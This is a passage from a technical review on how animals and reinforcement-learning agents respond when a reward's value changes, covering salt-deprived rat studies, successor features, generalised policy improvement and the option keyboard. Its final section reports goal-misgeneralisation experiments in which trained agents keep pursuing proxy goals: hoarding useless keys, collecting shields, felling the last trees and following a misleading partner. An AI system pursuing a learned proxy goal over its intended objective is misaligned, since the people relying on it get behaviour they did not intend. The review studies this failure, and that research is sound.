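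General excitement cannot explain the result, because the rats approached the sugar lever as much as before and went on ignoring the lever that predicted nothing. When salt later began to follow its lever again, the rats seemed to like the taste, but they approached the lever no more than they had before tasting the salt. After five days of free access to salt, the rats were tested again without liquid. They had lost most of their attraction to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime.

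The rat's own need for sodium signalled the reversal, but this need never occurred in training, as the amber light is new to an agent that has only ever seen green. The rat still responded correctly, which raises the question of where it got the information.

Zhang and colleagues offer a formula for the change but not much of an explanation. Multiplying by κ cannot turn a negative value positive, so for salt they add the logarithm of κ instead:

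new value = learned value + log κ

With a learned value of −1.3 and κ = 10, the new value is −1.3 + ln 10 ≈ 1.0, and any κ above about 3.7 makes the cue attractive. The formula fits the behaviour, but the modeller decides which version applies to each case and how large κ becomes.

Robinson and Berridge argue that the rat's memory of the lever's value could not by itself have made the rat approach, because that memory was wholly negative. The rat must also have remembered that the lever signaled a salty taste, and its brain must have re-evaluated that taste in the new state. In the notation of the previous section, the rat kept a record of the event, φ, separate from the weight, w.

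### The dopamine evidence

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists think carries a learning signal, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Robinson and Berridge looked for signs of dopamine's involvement in 21 other rats by measuring Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active. When salt-deficient rats encountered the salt lever, Fos was about 1,700% higher than in normal rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and over 450% higher in the area that contains many of the dopamine neurons. Deficiency without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places. But Fos shows only that neurons were active, not that they released dopamine. The paper's summary also lists an increase in the orbitofrontal cortex, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

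More direct measurements cast some doubt on the idea that dopamine makes the cue suddenly attractive. Van Swieten and Bogacz discuss an experiment by Cone and colleagues, who trained rats in normal sodium balance and then recorded their dopamine responses when they were sodium-deficient. If dopamine made the cue attractive, it should have risen when the cue appeared. Instead, it rose when the salt arrived, as it would in an animal that had never learned what the cue meant.

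van Swieten and Bogacz explain this by making learning itself depend on need. In their model, each trial changes the stored estimate V by an amount proportional to m²(r − V). They set m to 0.2 for a rat near sodium balance and to 2 for a deficient one, so the balanced rat learns a hundred times more slowly and has almost nothing stored when the test comes. That fits Cone's recordings, but a rat with nothing stored should not have run to Robinson and Berridge's lever. The same equations can accommodate those rats if m was negative in training, as it should be when salt is repellent. With m = −1, the square is positive and V climbs towards r as usual. The cue is then worth mV, which is negative in training and turns positive as soon as m does.

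Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded from dopamine neurons in six rats as they drank. Salt normally lowered the neurons' activity below its resting level, but in sodium-deficient rats it raised activity more than sugar did. When the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, deficient rats still drank as much salt as before. Verharen and colleagues conclude that the dopamine neurons detect the change in salt's value but that the change must arise elsewhere. Because they measured drinking, their result doesn't show whether a rat needs dopamine to approach a cue for salt.

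### Byrnes's reading and the objections to it

Steve Byrnes, who took part in the argument over Turner's essay on reward, discussed the salt experiment in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). He pointed out that every experience the rats had of the salt lever was bad, so no algorithm that learns about reward only from past rewards could have sent them towards it. The connection between lever and salt was arbitrary, so it could not be inborn either. He concluded that evolution had somehow given the rats a goal, to seek salt when short of it, that worked in a situation they had never been in and with an object their genes could not have specified.

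In Byrnes's preferred mechanism, one part of the brain learns a model of the world and makes plans, while another, largely inborn, part supplies reward. A module between them uses the taste of salt as a training signal to learn which patterns of activity in the first part tend to come just before salt. Its output signals to the inborn part that the rat is expecting salt. The inborn part can then apply a fixed rule, which is to issue reward if the signal is on and the body lacks sodium. Byrnes suggested that AI designers might copy this arrangement by training a module to recognise what a system is thinking about and rewarding the system for thinking about the right things.

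In a comment on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that it was badly misleading to say that evolution had succeeded in installing its goal. He argued that the rats ended up with no concept of the genetic fitness that evolution selected for, only a tangle of machinery that looks like a simple goal to humans because humans share it. Byrnes replied that he was comparing the programmer to the genome, not to natural selection, since the programmer would write the inborn part directly.

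Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, questioned the claim that reinforcement learning can't do what the rats did. He argued that a planning algorithm that can calculate the reward of any imagined state would work out that salt is good during a deficiency and go and get it. Byrnes answered that many planning algorithms can't calculate rewards this way and have to learn the reward function from rewards already received. He narrowed his claim to those algorithms, and Gleave accepted the new wording. This matters for reversal tests generally because it means the rats' advantage came from their access to the new values rather than from greater skill with levers.

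Others found the result less surprising than Byrnes did. Kevin Lacker noted that babies look for nipples before they have ever encountered one. Another commenter thought the result could be explained if the rat remembers that the lever means "salty", rather than "bad", and has an inborn urge for salt when its body runs low. Byrnes basically agreed, and said he was trying to fill in the details. He has since marked the essay as deprecated and points readers to a later one, which starts from an experiment with the opposite result.

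### Which actions follow the new value

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) takes that experiment from work by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although a rat that evaluated the outcomes afresh should have favoured the lever. Other rats, which had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before training, did favour the lever. The first group apparently had to learn by experience that sugar water is good when they are thirsty, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats needed no such experience with salt.

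Byrnes now thinks that delay explains much of the difference. The salt came as its lever withdrew, but a rat that presses for sugar water still has to walk over and open a flap to get it. He thinks that the inborn part of the brain gets a strong signal only about imminent tastes, and that actions several steps away from the outcome depend on values the animal has already learned. He does not claim to have proved this. Salt may be a special case, or the rats may at some point have eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of sodium, and generalised from that.

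His best evidence comes from an accident in a study that Balleine published in 1992. To get food, the rats had to press a lever and then push open the flap of the food tray, so the study tested two actions at once. Rats that trained while hungry and then took an extinction test while full kept pressing the lever frequently but did not go to the tray. Rats that trained while full and took the test while hungry pressed slowly but visited the tray often. In both groups, lever pressing matched the value food had during training, while tray visits matched its current value.

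A devaluation test shows what controls a particular action after a particular history of training. The full rats worked for food and then, seconds later, declined to collect it. The two actions were controlled differently, so it would be a mistake to ask whether the rats still had the goal of getting food. Similarly, the critic and the actor of the CoinRun agent differed in what they responded to in a level.

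Dickinson once observed the same split in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nausea only when he was close enough to see it. So an aversion to a food can exist without yet affecting the actions that lead to it. This is a reason to let animals taste the food again between the illness and the test. Repeated pairings of the food with illness do this automatically.

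An animal's action can change in the expected direction even if the animal isn't trying to get the outcome. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues gave rats access to salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door. When the experimenters made the rats sodium-deficient and sealed both doors, pressing depended on how much salt water the rats had tasted in training, as it would if they were pressing to get salt. But the rats whose lever had only produced plain water pressed just as much.

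## How the learning algorithm shapes the response to new rewards

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door opens into a west room, where the only way forward crosses a red object, and the right door opens into an east room, where the only way forward crosses a blue one. In training, crossing red earns a reward of 1 and crossing blue earns 0.5, so the agent learns to go left. An experimenter then starts the agent inside the west room many times, with the reward for crossing red changed to −1, before returning it to the doors. This is the revaluation design from the rat experiments. Whether the agent still goes left depends largely on what its learning algorithm has stored.

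### Three kinds of learner

A model-free learner stores an estimate of the return from each action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left door is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because red comes on the second step, and the right door is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The losses in the west room lower the stored value of crossing red to −1, but the left door's value stays at 0.9 because none of those trips began at the doors. The agent therefore goes left, and it will keep doing so if the experimenter has frozen its weights. Otherwise, each trip through the left door moves that door's value part of the way towards −0.9. If every update closes a tenth of the gap, the value falls to 0.72, then 0.56, then 0.41, so the agent crosses red three times before it switches to the right door.

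A model-based learner stores a map of where each action leads and the reward for each event. Back at the doors, it looks ahead along both routes, finds that the left one ends in a loss, and goes right on its first try. But good maps are hard to learn in complicated environments, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024, *Predictive representations*).

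The review's main subject is a compromise between these two. A learner with successor features stores how much of each kind of event it expects to follow an action, without recording what the events are worth. For the left door it stores 0.9 red and 0 blue, and for the right door 0 red and 0.9 blue. Once it has learned that red is worth −1, it multiplies and adds: −0.9 for left and 0.45 for right. It goes right at once, with about as little computation as the model-free learner. (An older version of the idea, the successor representation, predicts visits to individual places instead of kinds of events.)

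The successor learner can choose wrongly when the rewards stay the same but the layout changes. Suppose the experimenter swaps the two objects and lets the agent explore each room without going through the doors. The model-based learner corrects its map and goes right, where red now is. The successor learner goes left because it still predicts that the left door leads to red. It has to walk through that door again to correct the prediction.

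The successor learner also fails after some changes in reward. Suppose the east room always had a side exit to a green object, which the agent passed by in training because it was worth nothing. Green is now worth 3, so the best plan is to go through the right door and take the side exit. But the successor learner predicts that going through the right door leads to no green, because its prediction is based on what the agent used to do there. The new reward is therefore multiplied by zero and adds nothing to the door's estimated value. Researchers call this policy revaluation, because the right door becomes the better choice only if the agent also behaves differently behind it.

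| Change | Best door | Model-free | Model-based | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red costs a point | right | left | right | right |
| The objects swap rooms | right | left | right | left |
| Green is worth 3 | right | left | right | left |

The table gives each learner's predicted first choice on returning to the doors. Real systems can depart from these predictions. For example, a system that replays remembered trips between the phases can use new information to update its estimates of the doors without visiting them again.

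Outcome devaluation corresponds to the top row, where model-based and successor learners behave alike. A rat that stops pressing a lever for devalued food might therefore be looking ahead, or it might be combining a stored prediction of pellets with their new value. Distinguishing the two requires a test that changes the transitions or a policy revaluation test.

### Revaluation experiments with people

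In 2017 Momennejad and colleagues compared how people respond to changes in reward and changes in transitions. In their first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of three images that ended in a reward and rated which starting image led to more reward. In a middle phase, the sequences started from the second image. In some games the rewards at the ends of the sequences were swapped, and in others the links between the second and third images were. After either change, the starting image that had led to less reward now led to more, and the difference was the same for both kinds of change.

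People revised their ratings more after a change in reward than after a change in links. A pure model-based learner should have responded equally to both, and a pure model-free learner should have ignored both. A pure successor learner should have ignored the changed links, but people responded to them much more than they did in control games where nothing changed. A blend of successor predictions and planning could match the results. People also took longer to answer after the links had changed, as they would if they had fallen back on planning.

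However, people might learn about rewards more readily than about links. To address this, the researchers included policy revaluation in a second experiment. Policy revaluation changes only rewards, so a person who is merely quick to learn about rewards should do well on it, while a successor learner should fail.

This test gave an awkward result in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), an online study of 520 people who drink alcohol, half of them heavily enough to be at risk. The clearest evidence comes from 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. They first learned the best of four paths. They then experienced a change during nine trials that began partway along, and finally chose five times from the start without feedback.

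After a change in reward, these people usually switched to the new best path. After a change in transitions, they switched no more often than people did by mistake in the control condition. A successor learner would behave the same way in both cases. But they also handled policy revaluation about as well as ordinary changes in reward, which a standard successor learner should not be able to do. Exploring the neglected path during training would have put it into their predictions, but Musial and colleagues found that they had taken it on only about 1% of trials.

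Two explanations remain. People may plan with a map but update its rewards faster than its links, which the policy test was supposed to rule out. Or they may store successor predictions based on random wandering instead of their trained route. Random wandering leads everywhere, so these predictions include some green behind the right door. The second explanation fitted the choices slightly better (an average score of 141 against 148, where lower is better), but the standard errors were nearly 6, so the difference isn't decisive. People also responded fastest after a change in transitions, the opposite of the 2017 result, and Musial and colleagues treat this as evidence against planning.

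Both studies found that people adapt more easily to new rewards than to new links. The mechanism is less certain and may vary with the setting, since both light and heavy drinkers seemed to rely more on model-free learning when the same task took place in a virtual bar.

### When reward and punishment trade places

An algorithm can also use successor predictions in one part and not in another. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025) describes simulated agents that learned to reach a rewarded location and then had to adapt when the reward and a punishment swapped places. The actor and the critic each received the agent's position either as a successor representation or as a plain code that gives each location its own input and carries no information about which locations lead to which.

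Every agent needed more steps after the reversal, since the reward was now where the punishment had been. The increase was smallest when only the critic used the successor representation, and giving it to the actor made the increase larger. When only the actor used the successor representation, 148 of 500 runs ended before the agent had reached the new reward location 20 times, compared with 5 of 500 when both used it, 1 when neither did, and none when only the critic did.

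A plausible reason is that the successor representation encodes locations along the same route similarly. In the critic, this would let what is learned about the reversal at one location spread quickly to others on the route. In the actor, movement habits would spread just as quickly, including the habit of heading for the old reward. These agents were still learning and had to discover the reversal by being punished, so the result concerns how fast they relearned, not whether they could switch immediately.

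### From event counts to action values

The arithmetic at the doors is an instance of a general formula, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, derive in a few lines. They start from the product r = φ · w introduced earlier. The value of taking action a in situation s and following policy π afterwards is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

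Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Replacing each reward with its product gives

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector of successor features, ψ(s, a), is like the earlier Φ but starts from a particular situation and action instead of covering a whole episode.

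An agent can learn ψ in the same way that it learns ordinary values, because ψ obeys the same kind of recursive equation:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, π(s′))]

Here φ counts the events on the current step, s′ is the next situation, and π(s′) is the action the policy takes there. Event counts take the place of rewards in ordinary value learning. Since no reward appears in the equation, flipping the sign of a reward leaves ψ correct. The agent only has to relearn w, which is two numbers in the red-and-blue room.

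The formula works only if the reward is a weighted sum of the listed events. A bonus for collecting all the red objects before any blue one does not fit this form unless the designer lists "red before blue" as a separate event. *Reward Bases* (2024) applies a compressed version of the same idea to animals that seek several types of reward. When the worth of one type changes, the animal can recompute its values immediately, as Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats appeared to do.

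### Choosing from a library of policies

Multiplying ψ by new weights gives the value of an old policy under the new rewards. If the only stored policy seeks red, and red now costs a point, the result will be an accurate forecast of a bad outcome. To do better, the agent needs alternatives. Barreto and colleagues supply them with generalised policy improvement, or GPI. The agent keeps a library of policies, each with its own successor features. For every available action, it calculates the value under each stored policy and keeps the highest, then takes the action whose highest value is largest:

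chosen action = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

For example, an agent might have a library of two policies in a room with four red and four blue objects. On average, the red-seeking policy collects 4 red and 1 blue, and the blue-seeking policy collects 1 red and 4 blue. Without discounting, their values from the start of the episode are as follows.

| New weights (red, blue) | Seek red (4, 1) | Seek blue (1, 4) | Best possible |
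|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 4 |
| (−1, 0) | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Under (−1, +1) the library works well. The agent picks the blue-seeking policy and earns 3 of a possible 4 points, losing one to a red object it could have avoided. Under (−1, 0) it picks the same policy, which limits the loss but still touches a red object the agent has no reason to go near. Under (−1, −1) each policy loses five points. The agent's weights and predictions are correct, and it can calculate that both policies are bad, but the library contains no policy for avoiding both kinds of object.

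Adding a policy that stands still, with event counts of (0, 0), would fix the last two cases. It earns nothing when red and blue are worth something, so a designer who keeps only the best policies from training would have discarded it. The choice of library also matters in research on people. In the task used by *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025), GPI makes the same predictions as a model-based learner if the library includes every policy a person experienced in training. The predictions differ only if the library is restricted to the policies that were best in training, so the study used the restricted library to distinguish the two accounts.

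GPI chooses again at every step, so it can do better than any stored policy. The table instead treats the agent as committing to one policy at the start. For example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, three steps from a red object at one end and three steps from a blue object at the other. Its library holds one policy that walks to red and stops there, and another that does the same for blue. Each object now gives a reward of −1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 either policy has a value of −0.9² = −0.81 from the start.

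Suppose the agent has moved to a cell two steps from red and four from blue. If it steps towards red and then walks to blue, the loss comes on the sixth step and is worth −0.9⁵ = −0.59. If it steps towards blue, the loss comes on the fourth step, whichever object it then heads for, and is worth −0.73. So it steps towards red. Another step towards red would now lose a full point at once, while turning round and walking to blue is worth −0.66, so it turns round. It repeats these two moves until the episode ends and never touches either object.

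This agent would have a perfect avoidance score, although its library contains only approach policies. It turns back from the objects only because discounting makes a later loss count for less, so at each step it does better to delay the loss.

Barreto and colleagues prove that GPI does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every situation, provided the stored predictions are exact. It does strictly better if no single policy is best everywhere. If the calculated values can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is twenty times the error, so values off by 0.1 could leave the agent two points below the best policy in the library.

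### The 3D room experiment

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) describes the most relevant experiment for reward reversal. The agent moved through a three-dimensional room that contained five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. It saw only a small image from its own viewpoint, so it needed memory to keep track of what lay behind it. Whenever it touched an object, the object disappeared and another of the same type appeared somewhere else. Each episode lasted one minute.

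Each task assigned a numerical reward to each of four types of object. The library was built from base tasks, each of which gave a positive reward for one type of object and no negative rewards. The researchers then gave the agent nine new tasks, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative rewards, and some with both, such as +1 for one type and −1 for another.

The agent did not start with a list of event types, so the researchers used the rewards of the base tasks as the features. If one base task gives rewards for televisions and another for balls, predicting both rewards amounts to counting televisions and balls. The successor features then become ordinary value functions, one for each combination of a stored policy and a base task, and a network can learn them by standard methods.

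The researchers tested two versions of the agent. The transfer version kept its library fixed and learned only the four new reward weights. The continual version also learned a new policy for the current task and added it to the library. Three comparison agents had the same network architecture but learned the value of each action on the new task directly. One left the perception and memory learned on the base tasks unchanged, another could adjust them, and the third started from scratch.

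The transfer version performed well on the new tasks almost immediately, while the comparison agents needed many millions of steps to learn each one. On some tasks, they eventually matched or overtook it. The transfer version also did well on tasks with negative rewards, in some cases considerably better than the alternatives, even though no object in the base tasks had given a negative reward. The continual version outperformed the other agents on almost all the tasks.

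The continual version's results also suggest that the library lacked policies well suited to negative rewards. When all the new rewards were positive, the continual version kept switching among the old policies and did about as well as the transfer version. When some rewards were negative, it relied increasingly on the newly learned policy, and its score rose above that of the transfer version. This is the pattern the table of event counts would suggest. Policies for approaching things can limit the losses from a penalty, but an agent does better if it practises with the penalty.

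The scores are average rewards per episode, so they don't measure avoidance separately. They also include the agent's exploratory moves, which declined on a schedule to one choice in twenty and must have caused some penalised touches.

In a further test, the researchers used base tasks that could not represent every reward. The third and fourth types of object always had the same reward in these tasks, so the agent could not represent a task in which one was good and the other bad. If it meets both types equally often, its best approximation of +1 and −1 is 0 for each, so it in effect ignores them. This limitation hurt performance on some tasks, but generally not by much.

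Barreto and colleagues also consider, without testing it, what would happen if all the base rewards were negative. The agent could still represent every possible reward, because a negative weight can cancel a minus sign. However, standing still would be the best policy in every base task, so the library would contain several copies of it. Given a new task in which balls are worth a point, the agent could learn that balls are good, but it would have no stored way of reaching one that wasn't right next to it, and it couldn't improvise a route. By contrast, an agent that has only practised approach can improvise some avoidance, as in the corridor. The paper leaves open which set of base tasks would produce a good library for all rewards.

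The paper also bounds how far GPI can fall short of the best possible policy. If the agent can represent the new reward exactly and its predictions are exact, the shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (distance to the nearest base task)

where the distance is the largest difference between the two tasks' rewards on any one step. This is useful when the new task resembles an old one. In a full reversal, though, an event worth +1 becomes worth −1, so the distance from the original task is 2. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 40. But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10, and no policy can fall short by more than 20. For a library built only on the unreversed task, the theorem therefore promises nothing.

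### The option keyboard

GPI applies the same weights at every step, which can hurt performance when a task calls for approach in some places and avoidance in others. Suppose blue objects worth +1 each lie behind a row of red objects worth −1 each. The agent might do best to concentrate on avoiding red until it gets through a gap in the row, and then on reaching blue.

The option keyboard, introduced by Barreto and other colleagues in 2019, allows this. A second network, the meta-policy, takes the current situation as input and outputs a set of weights for the present step. GPI then picks an action as though those were the real reward weights. Near the row the meta-policy might output (−1, 0), and beyond it (0, 1). The name comes from a comparison with a piano, in which the stored policies are the keys and each set of weights is a chord. The meta-policy learns from the real rewards which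 weights to output. This is often easier than learning a policy from scratch, because the same weights can serve for many steps.

The keyboard can still produce only the behavior that its stored policies allow. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) therefore take up the question that the 2018 paper left open. Storing a best policy for every weighting often requires a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of event types. Their method instead starts with a single policy and trains the meta-policy to use it as well as possible. It then looks for weightings under which some action that the keyboard cannot produce would do better. If it finds any, it learns the best policy for one of them and adds that policy to the library, repeating the search until it finds no such weightings.

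Alegre and colleagues prove that the resulting library is no larger than the full set of best policies and that, with its meta-policy, it behaves optimally for every weighting in the range considered. In a simulated mining task with three event types, two or three stored policies were enough to perform nearly optimally. When a robot arm had to move a block, the method's lead over a GPI-based competitor grew as the number of possible targets rose from two to eight. These comparisons were strict because the method had to use half of its practice for the meta-policy. The method also learned to collect every object of one type before any of another, a rule that no fixed set of weights can express.

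Alegre and colleagues consider only weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1, so their guarantee for "any linear task" does not cover a task in which the reward for touching red changes from +1 to −1. A designer could get round this by listing each event twice, once as "red touched" and once as its negative, so that a positive weight on the second entry penalizes touching red. The guarantee would apply to the longer list, but doubling the number of event types makes the search harder, and the designer has to think of the reversal before training starts.

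### Inaccurate predictions

All these methods depend on good successor features, but networks often learn them badly. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026) traces part of the problem to the standard update. This update adjusts the network's prediction for the present situation to agree with its own prediction for the next one, while treating the second prediction as fixed. The paper's method accounts for the change in both predictions when the network changes.

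The researchers compared the two updates in five environments, including a grid of four rooms where six tasks gave different values to the same objects. After training on all six, agents averaged a return of 0.41 with the standard update and 3.38 with the new one. In the other environments, the improvement ranged from 24% to 85%. The new update also reduced the inconsistency between successive predictions by a factor of 5 to 46. The researchers used only three training runs for each method. They also tested the agents on tasks from training, so the scores reflect how well the agents retained and combined what they had learned, not how they responded to a reversal they had never encountered.

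Prediction errors could be especially harmful after a reversal. GPI selects the highest predicted value, so when touching red is penalised, it will favour any policy whose predicted number of red touches is too low. The policy that looks safest may just be the one with the largest underestimate.

### Where the new weights come from

Successor features let an agent use new reward weights quickly, but the agent must first be given those weights or work them out. Alegre and colleagues give the weights to the meta-policy as an input, so a change in the weights is a signalled reversal. In the 3D room, the agent had to estimate the weights from the rewards it received, so the tests with negative rewards were experienced reversals. Successor features do not help in a silent reversal, because the agent keeps multiplying accurate predictions by the old weights.

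Estimating the weights is a regression problem. After each step, the agent compares the reward it received with the reward it expected and corrects the weights of the events that occurred:

new w = w + α(r − φ · w)φ

If α is 0.5 and the agent estimates red's value at 1, the first penalised touch lowers the estimate to 0 and the second lowers it to −0.5. The new estimate then applies everywhere, including in rooms where the agent has never lost a point. The model-free agent at the doors, by contrast, had to relearn the value of each action that led to red.

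The same rule makes some reversals easier to discover than others. An agent that seeks red will soon find out that touching red is now penalized. But if red later becomes valuable again, an agent that has learned to avoid it won't find out, because the weight of red changes only when the agent touches it. The agent then has to touch red by accident or while exploring, unless it can learn the new value some other way, as a language model might from a written instruction. Evaluators who run reversals in both directions should therefore count how often the agent touched the object after each change, because an agent that never touched it had no chance to learn its new value from experience.

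## Agents that keep pursuing what no longer pays

Successor features represent what happens separately from how much reward it brings. The networks in the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation learn by actor-critic methods, which don't build in this separation. In four of these experiments, all from 2022, agents kept pursuing something that no longer helped them earn reward. The agents were small networks, each trained from scratch on a single kind of game. The reward rule stayed the same in all four games, so none of them is a reward reversal in the strict sense. Instead, surplus keys and shields became useless, while felling the last trees and following a bad partner reduced the agent's reward.

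### Surplus keys

In Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and locked chests. When the agent touches a key, the key goes into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the picture. If the agent touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward. Nothing else earns reward, so keys have a reward weight of zero throughout and are useful only for opening chests.

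Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so the agent did well by collecting keys and opening chests along the way. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the inventory, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easier goal to learn than opening chests because an agent achieves it more often.

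As long as the agent eventually gets to the chests, its detours barely reduce its discounted reward. The discount factor was 0.999 per step, so if collecting surplus keys delays the last chest by 35 steps, that chest is still worth 0.999³⁵ ≈ 0.97 of its full reward. Training would therefore only weakly discourage the habit, even if the agent sometimes encountered key-rich mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many key-rich mazes training must include to correct this behavior. In their 2025 version of the game, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and key-rich levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent could therefore open at most three chests in either kind, which makes the returns easier to compare. With standard training, agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the training levels were key-rich. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the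 coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to prevent most of the failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a proxy goal can survive just because levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare, since training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built a similar test on a 14 by 14 grid, which starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no points. The agent sees the whole grid and the number of shields it holds. It should therefore concentrate on shields while monsters remain, and on apples afterwards.

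The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw a grid without monsters. In testing, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. They shifted somewhat towards apples, but less than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

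Once the monsters had gone, the agents with longer training picked up shields about as often as a random agent did. Their avoidance score was therefore about 0, since the random agent is the baseline. This is the right result, because the only drawback of an extra shield is the time it takes to fetch, and an agent has no reason to avoid one.

Shah and colleagues point out that even the shortest training episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, because the agents earned reward for eating apples and never for picking up shields. But those episodes seldom included a situation in which choosing a shield over an apple was a mistake. The absence of monsters was visible at test, but the agents had had almost no opportunity to learn what it meant.

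### The last trees

In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, the pursued thing becomes harmful to the agent's own later reward. A grid of 10 by 10 cells holds up to ten trees. Chopping a tree earns +1 and removes it. If n trees are left, the probability that a new one appears is

0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln(11), with a minimum of one in a million

The probability that a new tree appears at each step is about 0.29 with nine trees standing and about 0.09 with one. The expected wait for a new tree is therefore about 12 steps if the agent leaves the last tree standing, and a million steps if it chops that tree down.

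This experiment had no separate test phase. The agent learned as it acted, in 256 copies of the grid that never reset. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. Its reward rose as it became more skilled, and for a while chopping faster always brought more reward. Then it cleared every tree from most of the grids, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It later learned to leave the trees mostly alone when only one to three remained, and the forests grew back. By the end of training it showed little tendency to chop when there were six or fewer trees, but chopped readily when there were seven or more. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent never recovered.

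Shah and colleagues interpret the crash as a misgeneralised goal, to chop trees as fast as possible instead of sustainably. The crash could equally well have happened because the agent had not learned that regrowth depends on how many trees are left. Before the first crash, it had always been too unskilled to run out of trees, so it had no experience from which to learn this. An agent that pursued only long-run return would have made the same mistake if it had the same gap in its learning. The later recovery is compatible with both explanations. Its slowness is little evidence of how deeply the agent had learned the habit, because an empty grid offers almost no reward to learn from.

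### A partner that leads the wrong way

The best-known of these experiments used an agent that DeepMind researchers had developed for another purpose. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to learn a task by watching someone else do it. Their agent moves through a hilly three-dimensional world with obstacles and several large coloured spheres, which it has to visit repeatedly in a particular order. The order changes from episode to episode, and the agent does not see it.

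The agent always earns +1 for the first sphere it enters. It then earns +1 for entering the next sphere in the order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. After a wrong sphere, it continues as if that sphere had been its first. Following the order in reverse earns the same rewards. Five spheres allow 24 different loops, two of which are correct, so a guess has a one in twelve chance of being right.

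The agent could work out the order by trial and error or follow a partner bot that knew it. During training, the partner disappeared and reappeared at random. The best strategy was to follow the partner while it was there and repeat the route from memory while it was away. The network had a memory for this, and it also received the previous step's reward as an input. As a side task, it had to predict the partner's position, which encouraged it to keep track of the partner, although nothing rewarded it for following.

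The trained agent copied its partner closely. In 1,000 trials, every correct loop it completed went in the direction its partner had shown, even though the other direction would have earned the same reward.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next, and kept it in view for the whole episode. The agent kept following the bot and lost more and more points, although the researchers had hoped it would start looking for the right order once it was penalised for following the bot to a wrong sphere.

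With an expert partner, the agent did about as well as the expert itself. With the anti-expert, its return was strongly negative and far below that of a random policy. An agent that acts randomly or does nothing usually finishes this task with a return of 0 or 1, presumably because it seldom enters a second sphere. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck in one place, which loses very little reward. It lost more with the anti-expert because it was skilled enough to keep up with it through a world full of obstacles.

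Shah and colleagues also tried a partner that behaved randomly. Under the rules, it should do less harm than an anti-expert. Suppose it picks each sphere at random from the four it is not in. After a wrong sphere, the follower has no set direction, so two of the four choices are right and the average reward is 0. Once the follower has a direction, only one choice in four is right and the average reward is −0.5. In the long run, 60% of choices are made with no set direction, so the follower loses an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points per sphere, compared with losing one point per sphere behind an anti-expert and gaining one behind an expert.

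Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to a signalled reversal because the agent observed its reward, unlike the agents in CoinRun and Keys and Chests. A single wrong sphere gave the network an input of −1. The reward was also the most reliable sign that something was wrong. In a world with five spheres, a bot that always chooses wrongly and never turns straight back will loop through all five, so its route looks the same as an expert's in an episode with a different order.

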